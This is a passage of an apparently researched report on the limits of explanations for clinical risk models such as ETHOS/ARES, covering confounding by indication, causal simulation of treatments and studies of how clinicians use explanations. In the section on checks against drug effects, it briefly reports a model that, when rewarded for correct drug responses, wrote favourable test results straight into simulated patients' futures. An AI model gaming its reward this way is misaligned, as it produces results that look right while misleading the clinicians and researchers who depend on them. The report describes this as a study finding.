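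The article does not explain what prompted the warning. Four reviewers reported on the original submission in April 2025, one of them reported again in May, and the paper went through three revisions. The timing would fit a reviewer's request, but an editor or one of the team's doctors could equally have suggested the warning.

*Foundation Model for Electronic Health Records*, the lead author's doctoral dissertation (Renc, 2025), discusses the same patient and also omits the warning. It lists "early warning with justification" among the uses of the explanations, along with simulating how the risk would change if a procedure were absent. The second use is subject to confounding by indication.

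The dissertation also explains the curve differently from the article. Renc describes 5A12012 as the start of mechanical ventilation, although it is the code for chest compressions. He attributes the fall in risk after the lactate test to later normal values, whereas in the article the risk falls at the test's own result, which was high. A doctor who relied on this account would think that the patient had been put on a ventilator and that the lactate was returning to normal, when the record showed a cardiac arrest and a high lactate. If the system's lead developer can misread the highlighted tokens, a doctor on a night shift could too, unless the display translates the codes.

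The dissertation describes a second way of explaining the score, which removes or masks single tokens and lists the ones that change the risk most. Its examples of what a clinician might see are recent low oxygen, the start of broad-spectrum antibiotics and a new diagnosis of pneumonia. Only the low oxygen has a good chance of passing the tests, because the antibiotics and the diagnosis record what doctors had already concluded.

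### The argument behind the warning

Renc and colleagues give their reason for the warning in a single clause. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. An entry for an intervention appears only after somebody has decided to intervene.
2. The jump in risk at that entry reflects how ill the patient already was when they decided.
3. An explanation can guide only decisions that are still open.

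It follows that the highlighted entry marks how ill the patient was and can't guide anyone's treatment.

The argument is especially strong for the risk of intensive care, because clinicians themselves decide who is admitted there. Hospitals generally look after patients on ventilators in intensive care, so once a patient on a ward or in the emergency department has a breathing tube, admission is almost certain. A model trained on such a hospital's records learns this routine. When ETHOS puts the risk at almost 1.0 after the tube, it is predicting the staff's own next step, which they don't need it to do.

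### When the entry comes before the act

Entries for emergency procedures are almost always made after the decision, and usually after the procedure as well. Planned treatment, however, may be ordered hours before it happens. Suppose that at noon a doctor orders a 3 pm scan with contrast dye for a patient whose kidneys are already working poorly. A warning that appears when the order enters the record leaves time to reconsider the scan. Hospitals already use this window for simpler warnings, such as alerts about drug allergies when a doctor enters a prescription.

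ARES can't exploit this window for procedures in its current form, because its procedure tokens come from billing codes and not from orders.

Many treatments also involve a series of decisions. After a doctor prescribes ibuprofen, staff give a dose three times a day until someone stops the drug. A highlight on the prescription comes too late to inform the decision to start ibuprofen, but it can still inform the decision to continue. Even with a breathing tube, staff usually consider every day whether the patient can manage without it, though a highlight may not help them decide, since they can already see the tube.

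### Severity or destination

The claim that the jump reflects severity fits the Boston patient less well than the caption suggests. The tube raised the estimated risk of intensive care to almost 1.0 but didn't raise the estimated risk of death. If the tube had shifted ETHOS's predictions toward those for a much sicker patient, both risks should have risen.

Hospital routine explains this better. A patient who needs a tube after an overdose of sedatives and a patient who needs one for severe pneumonia will both go to intensive care, though the first will often be awake and well within a day or two. The tube makes intensive care certain for both but is little guide to their chances of survival. The model may also have already inferred from earlier entries how ill the Boston patient was, so the tube added nothing. In either case, the jump in the intensive care curve doesn't measure severity,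 and "destination marker" would be a more accurate label for it.

The next procedure, chest compressions, fits the caption better. Its entry in the record raised the estimated risk of death to about 0.25. Clinicians start compressions because the heart has stopped, so the compressions didn't cause the danger, and the clinicians already knew about it without the risk curve.

The size of a jump is also easy to misinterpret. An entry can move the estimate a lot only if the model considered it improbable, so the large jump shows that ETHOS had given the tube a low probability. The staff had probably watched the patient's breathing get worse for some time, and they may have described it in notes, which ETHOS does not use. A large jump at an intervention is therefore weak evidence that something unexpected happened to the patient and better evidence that the model's estimate had not reflected what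 the staff could see.

### Decisions that remain open, and people who don't know

An explanation can guide only decisions that have not yet been made, and some decisions arise only after a patient is intubated. The team then has to choose the ventilator settings, find out why the patient's breathing failed, decide whether to move them to another hospital, and talk to the family. If the predicted risk of death rises to 0.25, the team might call the family an hour earlier than they otherwise would.

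In that case, the score would be useful but the explanation still wouldn't be. The people making the decision had just done the chest compressions, so they would learn nothing from a display that highlights them. Attributing risk to the breathing tube also wouldn't help them decide whether pneumonia, fluid in the lungs or asthma caused the breathing failure. An explanation that left out the staff's own actions and divided the risk among earlier results might help them find the cause if it highlighted, for example, a white cell count that nobody had followed up.

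Other people in the hospital may not know about the tube. Renc and colleagues suggest that bed managers could use ARES to anticipate demand for intensive care several hours ahead. A jump in risk after an intubation gives much less notice, but the bed manager may still see it before anyone calls. Suppose five patients in the emergency department have intensive care risks of 0.98, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.07. If the estimates are well calibrated, the manager can add them up and expect to need about two beds. The calculation uses only the scores, and for the first patient, who was just intubated, a plain list of new intubations would do nearly as well. Still, the late jump passes the first two tests for the manager, although it fails both for the doctor who inserted the tube.

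### Late jumps in a review

A late jump in the risk score can also be useful after the patient has left, when the hospital reviews what happened, because the reviewers are deciding how to treat future patients.

In such a review, the useful part of the curve is often the part before the jump. The Boston patient's composite risk was about 0.41 around the time of the lactate test, about twice the overall rate of 20 per cent for admissions ending in one of the three outcomes. A reviewer could ask whether staff should already have gone to the bedside at that level of risk. If the risk had been 0.05 until the tube went in, the reviewer would conclude that ETHOS had given no warning. The composite includes a long stay, so 0.41 doesn't necessarily mean that the patient was in danger. To judge that, the reviewer would need the separate curves for death and intensive care.

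A hospital could learn more from pooling many cases than from a single curve. It could take, say, 50 unplanned transfers to intensive care and find the entry at which each patient's risk first passed a chosen threshold. If that entry was an intubation or another procedure in 35 of them, the model warned staff before they acted in at most 15 cases, or 30 per cent. Although each of the 35 explanations would have been useless to the doctor at the time, together they would give the hospital good reason not to use the system as an early warning, whatever its AUROC.

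### Entries the warning does not cover

Most entries in ARES's timelines are not procedures, and the argument doesn't apply to a routine blood result that nobody has seen. Procedures probably account for a larger share of the big jumps in risk than of the tokens, but Renc and colleagues don't report how many of the jumps come from each kind of entry.

The argument applies to more than the invasive procedures mentioned in the caption, because any entry a clinician initiates follows a decision. Orders and prescriptions are more likely to mislead a reader than the tube, which is obviously a response to serious illness. A jump in risk at an order for antibiotics looks more like a discovery. In the first version of Epic's sepsis model, much of the apparent ability to predict sepsis disappeared once researchers excluded the scores that followed such orders.

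A display could hide clinician-initiated entries or label them. If it hid them, the screen would show a near-certain risk of admission to intensive care for the Boston patient without a reason, and a reader might attribute the risk to whichever token remained. Labelling seems better because a note such as "recorded after staff intubated the patient" would keep the explanation faithful to the model and show the reader that the estimate reflects what staff have already done.

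### Early explanations that still fail

Even if the same jump had come earlier, it might not have been actionable, because arriving in time satisfies only the first test. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death at 24 per cent at 6 am, before anyone has noticed a problem, against a baseline of 4 per cent. These invented credits account for the difference.

| Entry | Credit | Why a doctor might or might not act on it |
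|---|---|---|
| Age of 84 | +8 points | She knows it and can't change it |
| Heart failure, diagnosed three years ago | +5 points | She knows it, and the patient is already on treatment |
| Emergency admission | +4 points | It has already happened |
| Breathing rate up from 16 to 22 | +2 points | Possibly new, and it may have a treatable cause |
| Insulin | +1 point | She could stop it, but that would be dangerous |

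All five entries arrived before any decision about the patient's deterioration. Only the breathing rate might pass all four tests, and a display of the top three entries would leave it out. The insulin entry is the most dangerous of the five, because insulin is easy to change and the risk attributed to it comes from the diabetes it treats.

When entries are ranked by credit, those that call for action will probably often appear below stable facts such as age and old diagnoses. Stable facts are good predictors of death, so they tend to get a lot of credit, while the entries that call for action are often small recent changes. The ranking shows what makes this patient's risk differ from the baseline, but a doctor on her morning round wants to know what has changed and what she should do about it.

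Hardt and colleagues' baseline would remove the age, the heart failure and the emergency admission, because all of them precede the last visit, and it would move the breathing rate to the top. But it treats everything before that visit as something the clinician has already taken into account, so it will not highlight a result she overlooked yesterday.

The same distinction applies to the sepsis model at the Michigan health system, whose scores preceded the first order by a median of 7.1 hours. That can leave plenty of time to act, but Wong and colleagues measured the lead time of the score, not of any explanation. An alert that highlighted only age and previous admissions might still save the patient by sending a doctor to look, but she would have to find out for herself what was wrong.

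### Single decisions and audits

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that explanations can guide the care of individual patients. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make models transparent or reduce bias, as people had hoped. They recommend thorough validation of the models as a more direct way to achieve these goals. They consider explanations useful for describing how a model behaves in general, for example when developers or auditors look for faults.

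Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the critics' reason in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, a reply to this and other criticisms. A user often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, so they fall back on an intuition that nothing in the explanation supports. The four tests add a reason that doesn't depend on the user's judgement. An explanation that comes late or repeats what the ward already knew can teach an auditor something, but not the doctor treating the patient.

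Cinà and colleagues answer that the criticism applies mainly to images. A single pixel has no meaning, so when a method highlights the region of a scan that contains a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Entries in a health record have clear meanings, so if a method highlights a patient's body-mass index and glucose, a clinician may be able to judge from this alone whether the model's output is sensible.

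A clinician can notice that a highlighted glucose result belongs to another patient, or that a highlighted weight is a typing error, which nobody could do with a single pixel. But an entry whose meaning is clear to the clinician can play a different role in the model. Clinicians know what a breathing tube is, but the model may use it as a sign of severe illness, of which ward the patient will go to next, or of both. With sequence models, whether an entry's meaning is clear also depends on how it is displayed. A single character of a procedure code is more like a pixel than a glucose result, and the misreading of 5A12012 in Renc's dissertation shows that even a complete code can be hard to interpret.

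Cinà and colleagues also question the sharp distinction between single cases and audits. Clinicians who see explanations daily can report the odd ones, and these reports may reveal a fault that affects many patients. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a doctor who distrusts a prediction because the model treated as harmless certain laboratory results that she finds worrying. She would weigh the explanation against her other evidence, as doctors already do when a scan suggests an infected mass but the blood shows no sign of infection.

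That example has some force, because the explanation fails the third and fourth tests and is still useful. The doctor learns when to disregard the score, though not what to treat. In terms of the earlier calculation, this has value whenever the score would otherwise have changed her decision for the worse. If she was about to send a patient home because of a low score, seeing that the model had ignored a worrying result could lead her to keep the patient in hospital. The explanation helps only if it is faithful, and an unfaithful one could just as easily lead her to disregard a good score.

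Cinà and colleagues also see a use for explanations before a model reaches patients. Developers could drop a clinically implausible model before paying for a trial, and trial designers could use explanations to decide which patient characteristics to balance between the groups. Caruana and colleagues' asthma curve is a good example of the kind of implausible result developers could catch. However, an implausible credit, like the one for age in the simulated kidney patients, is a reason to investigate a model before discarding it.

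The two sides agree on the fourth test, and neither claims that a clinician can tell what to treat from a highlighted entry alone. Cinà and colleagues state that explanations are generally not evidence of treatment effects, and that they have a causal interpretation only if the model itself is causal. They also accept that explanations can't replace trials. They therefore disagree with Ghassemi and colleagues mostly about whether explanations help a clinician decide how much to trust a score.

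### Independent review under American law

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it asked developers for a plain-language description of how the algorithm works, an account of the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also wanted clinicians to see relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs. The 2026 revision relaxed the agency's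 position on some software that gives a single recommendation, but the condition of independent review remains because it is in the statute.

None of this requires token-level attributions. The FDA's list is mostly about the model in general, and a developer could satisfy much of it without computing any. Software also doesn't need to be explainable to reach the market by the ordinary route. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reports that a substantial share of the AI-based devices the FDA had cleared or approved by then used black-box models. The article cautions against requiring explanations for such models, since at present this would mean adding a second model to explain the first one after the fact. It contrasts black-box models with interpretable ones, which apply a known formula, fixed in advance, to every input, as the NEWS points table does.

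The tube highlight fails all four tests, but it can still help a doctor review the basis for the score, which is a different task from finding something to treat. If she sees that the intensive care risk rose because of the tube, she knows that the estimate depends on her own team's decision, and she can set it aside. However, she can review only part of the score this way. She can confirm that the patient has a tube, but she can't judge whether it justifies a risk of 0.98 or 0.80. With NEWS, a nurse can check the whole calculation by adding up seven numbers.

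In its guidance, the FDA has treated software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. ARES estimates the risk of death and intensive care for patients in an emergency department, where many decisions are critical and time-sensitive. In 2022, the agency also said that the exemption does not cover software that gives a risk score for a specific disease or condition. A hospital product built on ARES would therefore probably need the FDA's authorisation, however good its explanations were. Even without the law, an emergency doctor may not have time to read a curve of 1,000 tokens before the patient needs a breathing tube.

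## Estimating risk under different treatments

A doctor deciding whether to intubate a patient needs to know the risk of death with and without intubation. Van Geloven and colleagues call these potential risks, and consider the pair more useful than the difference alone. A treatment that halves a risk of 1 per cent may not be worth its side effects, and a patient whose risk stays at 95 per cent even with the treatment may decide against it. An attribution only divides a single risk among the entries in the patient's record, so it doesn't provide either potential risk.

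### Averaging over severity

Suppose severity is the only thing that affects both who gets a tube and who dies. The risk if doctors gave treatment a to everybody is then

risk under a = Σₛ P(death | a, s) × P(s)

where P(death | a, s) is the death rate among patients of severity s who received a, and P(s) is the share of all patients with that severity. Statisticians call this standardisation, and it is the same calculation as the back-door adjustment described earlier. The raw death rate among treated patients adds up the same death rates but weights them by P(s | a), the share of treated patients with each severity. In the invented cohort of 10,000, the weights alone made a tube that halved the risk of death look as if it raised it almost eightfold. For one patient, the doctor needs only the death rates at that patient's severity.

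A patient's condition also changes after treatment starts. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients intubated on Monday have good oxygen readings on Tuesday, compared with 40 per cent of similar patients without a tube. The risk of death is 10 per cent after good readings and 40 per cent after poor ones, and the tube has no other effect. The risk is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 per cent with the tube and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 per cent without it. Deleting the tube from Wednesday's record would miss this 12-point effect because Tuesday's readings would stay the same. To estimate the effect, one has to start from Monday and let the later readings depend on the treatment.

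The g-formula generalizes this calculation to any number of steps. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (2026), which deals with stem cell transplants, computes it by simulation. Statistical models fitted to past patients generate many hypothetical patients, step by step, under each treatment strategy. ETHOS estimates risk in much the same way, so one might hope that a record model could compare treatments too.

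### Three assumptions

The formula gives the right answer only under three assumptions, and hospital records strain all of them.

There must be no unmeasured confounding, which means that among patients the formula treats as alike, the doctor's choice of treatment must not depend on anything else that affects their risk. But doctors act partly on things that codes and results leave out. If two patients have the same breathing rate and oxygen level, the doctor may intubate only the one who looks exhausted. ETHOS doesn't use clinical notes, so it can't distinguish them.

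Every kind of patient must sometimes get each treatment, since otherwise a model can only extrapolate. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, tested how well methods extrapolate. They took real intensive care records, replaced the treatments with simulated doses, and added responses of a known size. They then asked 16 standard methods to predict the effect of a dosing schedule that no patient had received, and none did better than predicting no effect. Another method, which had the general form of the responses built in, recovered part of the effect from the same records. Knowledge from outside the records, such as pharmacology, may therefore make up for some of the missing data.

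These two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Adding more entries to the formula makes unmeasured confounding less likely, but it also splits the patients into smaller groups, some of which may contain nobody who got the other treatment.

The treatment must also be well defined. "Intubation" can mean a tube placed calmly as a patient tires or one placed during a cardiac arrest. A drug code may not include the dose, and a patient may not receive a drug that was ordered. If a token covers several treatments, the estimated risk applies to whatever mix of them the hospital used.

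### Inserting a treatment into a timeline

Comparing treatments looks easy with a generative model. One simulates a batch of futures from the patient's timeline with an added treatment token and another batch without it, then compares the number of deaths. *EHR-MPC* (2026) uses such simulations to compare candidate treatments for sepsis.

The model has learned what follows an order in a hospital where doctors choose the orders. Let u be everything relevant about the patient that the record leaves out. The simulation in effect averages over u with the weights P(u | record, order), but the doctor needs the weights P(u | record), because adding an order token to the record doesn't change the patient's condition.

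Suppose 10 per cent of high potassium results are false because of burst blood cells. Suppose also that doctors order potassium chloride, which raises potassium, for 20 per cent of patients with a false high result and, by mistake, for 0.5 per cent of patients with a true one. Then 82 per cent of patients with both a high result and this order had a false result. If the model has learned this pattern, most of the futures it simulates after the order will contain a normal potassium result, and a reader might conclude that potassium chloride lowers potassium.

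Removing a treatment from the timeline causes the opposite error. A timeline with low blood pressure and no vasopressor resembles that of a patient whose doctors saw no need for one, so the simulated futures will tend to be too optimistic.

The model also simulates doctors' decisions. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, edited the records of patients admitted to a Tokyo hospital with covid-19. When they raised the level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, more simulated patients died and more received the antiviral drug remdesivir. When they raised creatinine, simulated deaths rose but remdesivir use fell, as one would expect, since guidelines advise caution with the drug in kidney disease. They didn't edit the treatments, because they thought this would require causal modelling. *Medical world models* (2026),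 a review, also warns that a model trained naively on records may learn how clinicians behaved rather than how patients would have fared under other care.

### Checks against known drug effects

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, inserted drugs into MIMIC-IV timelines and compared the simulated results with the effects expected from trials and pharmacology. As expected, warfarin raised the simulated clotting time and steroids raised glucose. But insulin also raised glucose, presumably because doctors give it to patients whose glucose is high. Shuffling each patient's history halved the steroid effect but hardly changed the insulin effect, which suggests that the insulin effect was a general association that depended little on the individual patient.

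They count six of ten comparisons as correct. One of the six is that vasopressors raise mortality, which they attribute to confounding by indication. This result accurately reflects which patients get vasopressors, but using it to guide treatment would be dangerous. Only four of the ten comparisons reflect what the drugs do in the body.

They also tried rewarding an earlier version of the model for correct drug responses. It got all three comparisons right before this training and none after it, because it had learned to write favourable test results directly into the treated patients' futures.

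In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far. They trained a transformer on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients from a Massachusetts health system. In each test, they inserted an order at the moment when doctors would typically act, then compared the simulated futures with ones in which they blocked the drugs under test. They chose the outcomes and the expected direction of each effect in advance.

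The model did well on side effects. Insulin raised the predicted probability of dangerously low glucose by 3.1 percentage points, while the other drugs tested in that situation raised it by at most 0.6. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect vital signs within hours, barely changed the predictions. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so estimates of side effects are less prone to confounding by indication.

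The transformer did poorly at predicting how treatments affect the values they are meant to correct. After a high potassium result, insulin raised the predicted probability that the next result would be below 5.5 by 1.8 points, as it should. But potassium chloride, which should have lowered that probability, raised it by 1.3 points. Lowering a ventilated patient's oxygen supply improved the predicted oxygen saturation about as much as raising it did, and norepinephrine, a vasopressor, slightly lowered the predicted chance of an adequate blood pressure. A conventional decision-tree model trained on the same records did worse. Its predictions moved in the wrong direction by 11 points for insulin and 15 for norepinephrine. The problem therefore seems to lie more in the records than in the transformer.

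### Checks against randomised trials

Lyu and colleagues also imitated two trials. In the ROSE trial, drugs that paralyse the muscles made no difference to deaths among patients with severe lung injury. The model's estimate was consistent with this, at a change of +1.3 points (interval −2.6 to +5.1). This match is weak evidence, because no single order changed the predicted risk of death by more than about 2.5 points in either imitation. The RECOVERY trial was a harder test because the treatment worked. In the trial, dexamethasone multiplied the risk of death among ventilated covid-19 patients by 0.64. The model's estimate was 0.95, and the two intervals do not overlap. The imitation differed from the trial in other ways, such as identifying covid-19 from discharge codes.

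Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*. They trained their model, HealthFormer, on repeated, detailed measurements from more than 15,000 volunteers in a research cohort. For 41 comparisons from published trials, they built synthetic patients to match each trial's participants, added the treatment, and predicted the change. The predicted direction was right in all 41, and the predicted size fell within the trial's confidence interval in 30. Examples of accurate and inaccurate predictions are below.

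| Treatment and measure | Change predicted | Change in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% |

A model that predicted improvement after any treatment would also score 41 out of 41 on direction, because the trials Lutsker and colleagues list all found improvements. Unlike Lyu and colleagues, they did not test an opposite treatment. The accuracy of the predicted effect sizes is better evidence, and it is impressive for ezetimibe and amlodipine. Doctors prescribe these drugs mainly because of a cholesterol or blood pressure reading, which the model has, so unmeasured confounding is probably a smaller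 problem than in intensive care. The model's error on statins illustrates the third assumption, since its statin tokens don't distinguish moderate from intensive treatment. Lutsker and colleagues say that their predictions are not causal estimates.

A simple control would show whether a simulator uses the treatment at all. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, trained each simulator twice, once with the full description of a trial and once with the treatment hidden, on trials from an American registry. The measure is

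interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the treatment) / (squared error without it)

A conventional model removed 21 per cent of the error of a trivial guess when given the full trial description, but 30 per cent when the treatment was hidden. Its interventional skill was therefore negative (−0.12), and its accuracy came from learning what results are typical for each disease and type of trial, not from understanding treatments. Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose language model, had an interventional skill of 0.20. These systems predict the average results of trials, not the course of one patient, but hiding the treatment would also work as a control for models of patient records.

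### What a risk score assumes about treatment

Most developers of risk scores don't set out to estimate risk under a treatment, but doctors use the scores to choose treatments. Van Geloven and colleagues describe "causal blind spots" in the three usual ways developers handle treatment. One way is to include the treatment as an input, as the PREDICT equations do with blood pressure drugs, but confounding by indication then distorts the comparison between predicted risk with and without the treatment.

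Model developers can also restrict the data to patients who all had the treatment, or all went without it. All 58 studies in a review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, included only patients already on the machine. Eleven aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. A model built on such data can't estimate the risk without ECMO, and its estimate of the risk with ECMO applies only to the kind of patient doctors already chose to put on it.

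Model developers can also ignore the treatment, which gives the risk under current care. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, ignores statins that people started during the ten years of follow-up. Someone's estimated risk may therefore be low partly because similar people started taking statins. The asthma patients with pneumonia had low scores for the same reason.

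ARES also estimates risk under current care. Its simulated futures contain the treatments that doctors at the Boston hospital tended to give between 2008 and 2019, so a 5 per cent risk of death means 5 per cent if the patient receives that care. Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to state which treatment conditions a prediction assumes. For a model meant to guide treatment, they recommend starting the prediction period at the treatment decision, using only inputs from before it, and adjusting for whatever influenced the doctors' choice. Ordinary prediction methods give valid estimates of risk under a given treatment only with data from randomised trials, which are often small and exclude many patients.

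### Showing the expected treatments beside the risk

A display can at least show which treatments are assumed in a risk estimate. In *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the first 24 hours of 18,335 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III. The network predicts both death in intensive care and the probability of 13 interventions, including vasopressors, transfusions and ventilation.

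In one example, two men in their eighties had just had heart bypass surgery, and both were in the lowest tenth for risk of death. The model predicted that one would need diuretics and the other a transfusion, extra fluid and vasopressors, which is roughly what happened. A doctor who saw only the risk scores might have moved either man to a quieter ward. The predicted treatments would have shown her that the second man's low risk probably depended on close care.

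This only partly solves the problem, because it shows what care the risk assumes but not what the risk would be under other care. The predictions also vary in quality, with an AUROC of 0.90 for antibiotics but only 0.63 for ventilation, the intervention that matters most in the Boston case. Loreaux and colleagues had not tested the display with clinicians.

ARES could produce such a display with little extra computation, since its simulated futures already contain procedures and drugs. But it would be a mistake to estimate a treatment's effect by comparing the futures with and without it. If 9 of 30 simulated patients with a breathing tube die, and 2 of 70 without one, the gap mostly reflects which simulated patients became ill enough to need a tube. This confounding by indication carries over from the records into the simulations.

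### The smallest change that lowers the score

Another kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, looks more like advice. Software searches for the record x′ that is closest to the patient's record x and has a score below some target:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ target

A counterfactual explanation of a risk score might be "the risk would be below 20 per cent if the lactate were normal". The counterfactual here is a different record, whereas in a trial it is a different treatment of the same patient.

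The earlier lactate example shows how this can go wrong. Deleting the lactate lowered the predicted risk only from 30 to 25 per cent, so to get below 20 per cent by removing one entry, the software must remove the entry for the vasopressor, a drug that may be keeping the patient alive. For the woman in the PREDICT example, it might likewise suggest stopping her blood pressure drug.

Other suggestions, such as not ordering a lactate test, would lower many scores but leave the patient just as ill. Developers often try to prevent useless advice by restricting the search to things that people can change. This removes suggestions such as being younger but keeps treatments and orders, whose associations with risk are the most likely to mislead.

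The search is still a fair way to find out what a model depends on. To use it for advice, one would have to search over treatments instead of entries and score each one by the patient's estimated risk under it. Estimating that risk again requires the three assumptions.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients even if it still predicts accurately after a hospital adopts it. In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor predicted survival,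 so they lose the treatment, even though it was helping them because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

With some invented numbers, suppose that half of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours, which radiotherapy does not help.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 500 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing | 60% | 20% | 400 | 0.71 |

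A hundred more patients die, yet the model's AUROC rises because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better. An attribution would not reveal the problem either, because it would correctly assign the risk to the growth rate, which any oncologist would find plausible.

The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps every group and the hospital gives it only to patients predicted to do well, the AUROC can't fall. This is true whether the policy does harm, by taking treatment away from the other patients, or good, by treating some patients where none were treated before. Conversely, if a hospital starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of them die, the AUROC falls,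 and managers may withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed frequencies, doesn't show whether a model is useful or harmful. In the example, the model predicts 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, and only 20 per cent survive after the change, so a calibration check would detect the difference. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model stays calibrated before and after adoption only if it changes no treatment that affects outcomes. A useful model must therefore lose some calibration, as a harmful one does.

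Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the theorem doesn't show how common such harm is. But the kind of policy it describes exists. Some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. To find out whether such a score helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

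## What clinicians do with explanations

The kind of trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for risk scores could also test explanations. Some clinicians would see the score alone, others would see it with its explanation, and researchers would compare their patients' outcomes. In most studies of explanations, researchers instead ask clinicians whether they like an explanation or whether it makes them trust the model. Fewer studies record whether clinicians follow the model's advice, and fewer still check whether their decisions improve.

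Following a model's advice more often doesn't always improve a doctor's decisions. Suppose a doctor must either admit each patient or send them home, and an explanation makes her follow the model in 90 of 100 cases instead of 70. If the model is always right, she makes 20 more correct decisions. If it is right half the time and she can't tell when, she gains 10 correct decisions and loses 10.

### Three explanations of the same warning

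In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that credit single values at single times, which is close to the attributions this report covers. They trained a neural network on 284,302 hospital admissions in Chicago to estimate a ward patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom the model rated as high risk, with three explanations of each warning.

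The attribution came from Integrated Gradients, with the median of 100 training patients as the baseline. The counterfactual explanation showed what changes to the record would move the risk out of the top 5 per cent. The rule listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and a lactate above 1.4, that would probably keep the risk high even if the other values changed.

For each patient, participants first chose the five features they thought best indicated the risk and could revise the list after each explanation. They also rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages.

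| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of five features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions came first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals prioritize them, but the effects were modest. All the average ratings fell between neutral and "agree somewhat", and a typical explanation changed less than one place in the list of five. When participants rated the three types again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

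The study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high risk, so believing the model was always the right response. Participants also didn't have to choose a treatment, so a change in the list shows that the explanation affected what they thought, but not whether it would have affected what they did.

In the paper's example, the attribution gives a large credit to the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving, which staff had set. The counterfactual explanation lowers the risk partly by lowering the oxygen. A nurse who took this as advice could harm the patient. The display also rescaled the credits, so the oxygen's 4.5 means 4.5 standard deviations above the average credit, not 4.5 points of risk.

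Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important features. A short list is quicker to read, but it can leave out the entry a doctor could act on, as with the 84-year-old's breathing rate.

The layout of an explanation may matter more to readers than the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared Shapley values with a form of deletion among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood the deletion explanations better and trusted them more. But once the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between deletion presented as text and Shapley values presented as a chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text. A hospital can't use ratings like these to decide which method's figures to show when the two disagree.

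Many evaluations are much smaller. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated Shapley explanations favourably, but the paper cautions that this is not evidence of clinical benefit.

### Following advice, right or wrong

A thesis by Orlowska shows that clinicians can like an explanation and still make poor decisions. Clinicians judged whether covid-19 patients needed to be in hospital, given a model's recommendation and one of two kinds of explanation. They found Shapley values easier to understand and more helpful than the other kind. They followed the model 86 per cent of the time, although it was right in only half of the cases.

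If both percentages describe the same set of decisions, then of every 100 recommendations, 50 were wrong and clinicians followed 86. Even if they followed all 50 correct ones, they must have followed at least 36 of the wrong ones. The explanations did not help them reject most of the errors, though they might have followed the recommendations just as often without explanations.

By contrast, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit. But it showed participants only correct advice, which it acknowledges as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more likely to follow it also makes them more accurate, whether or not it helps them judge the advice.

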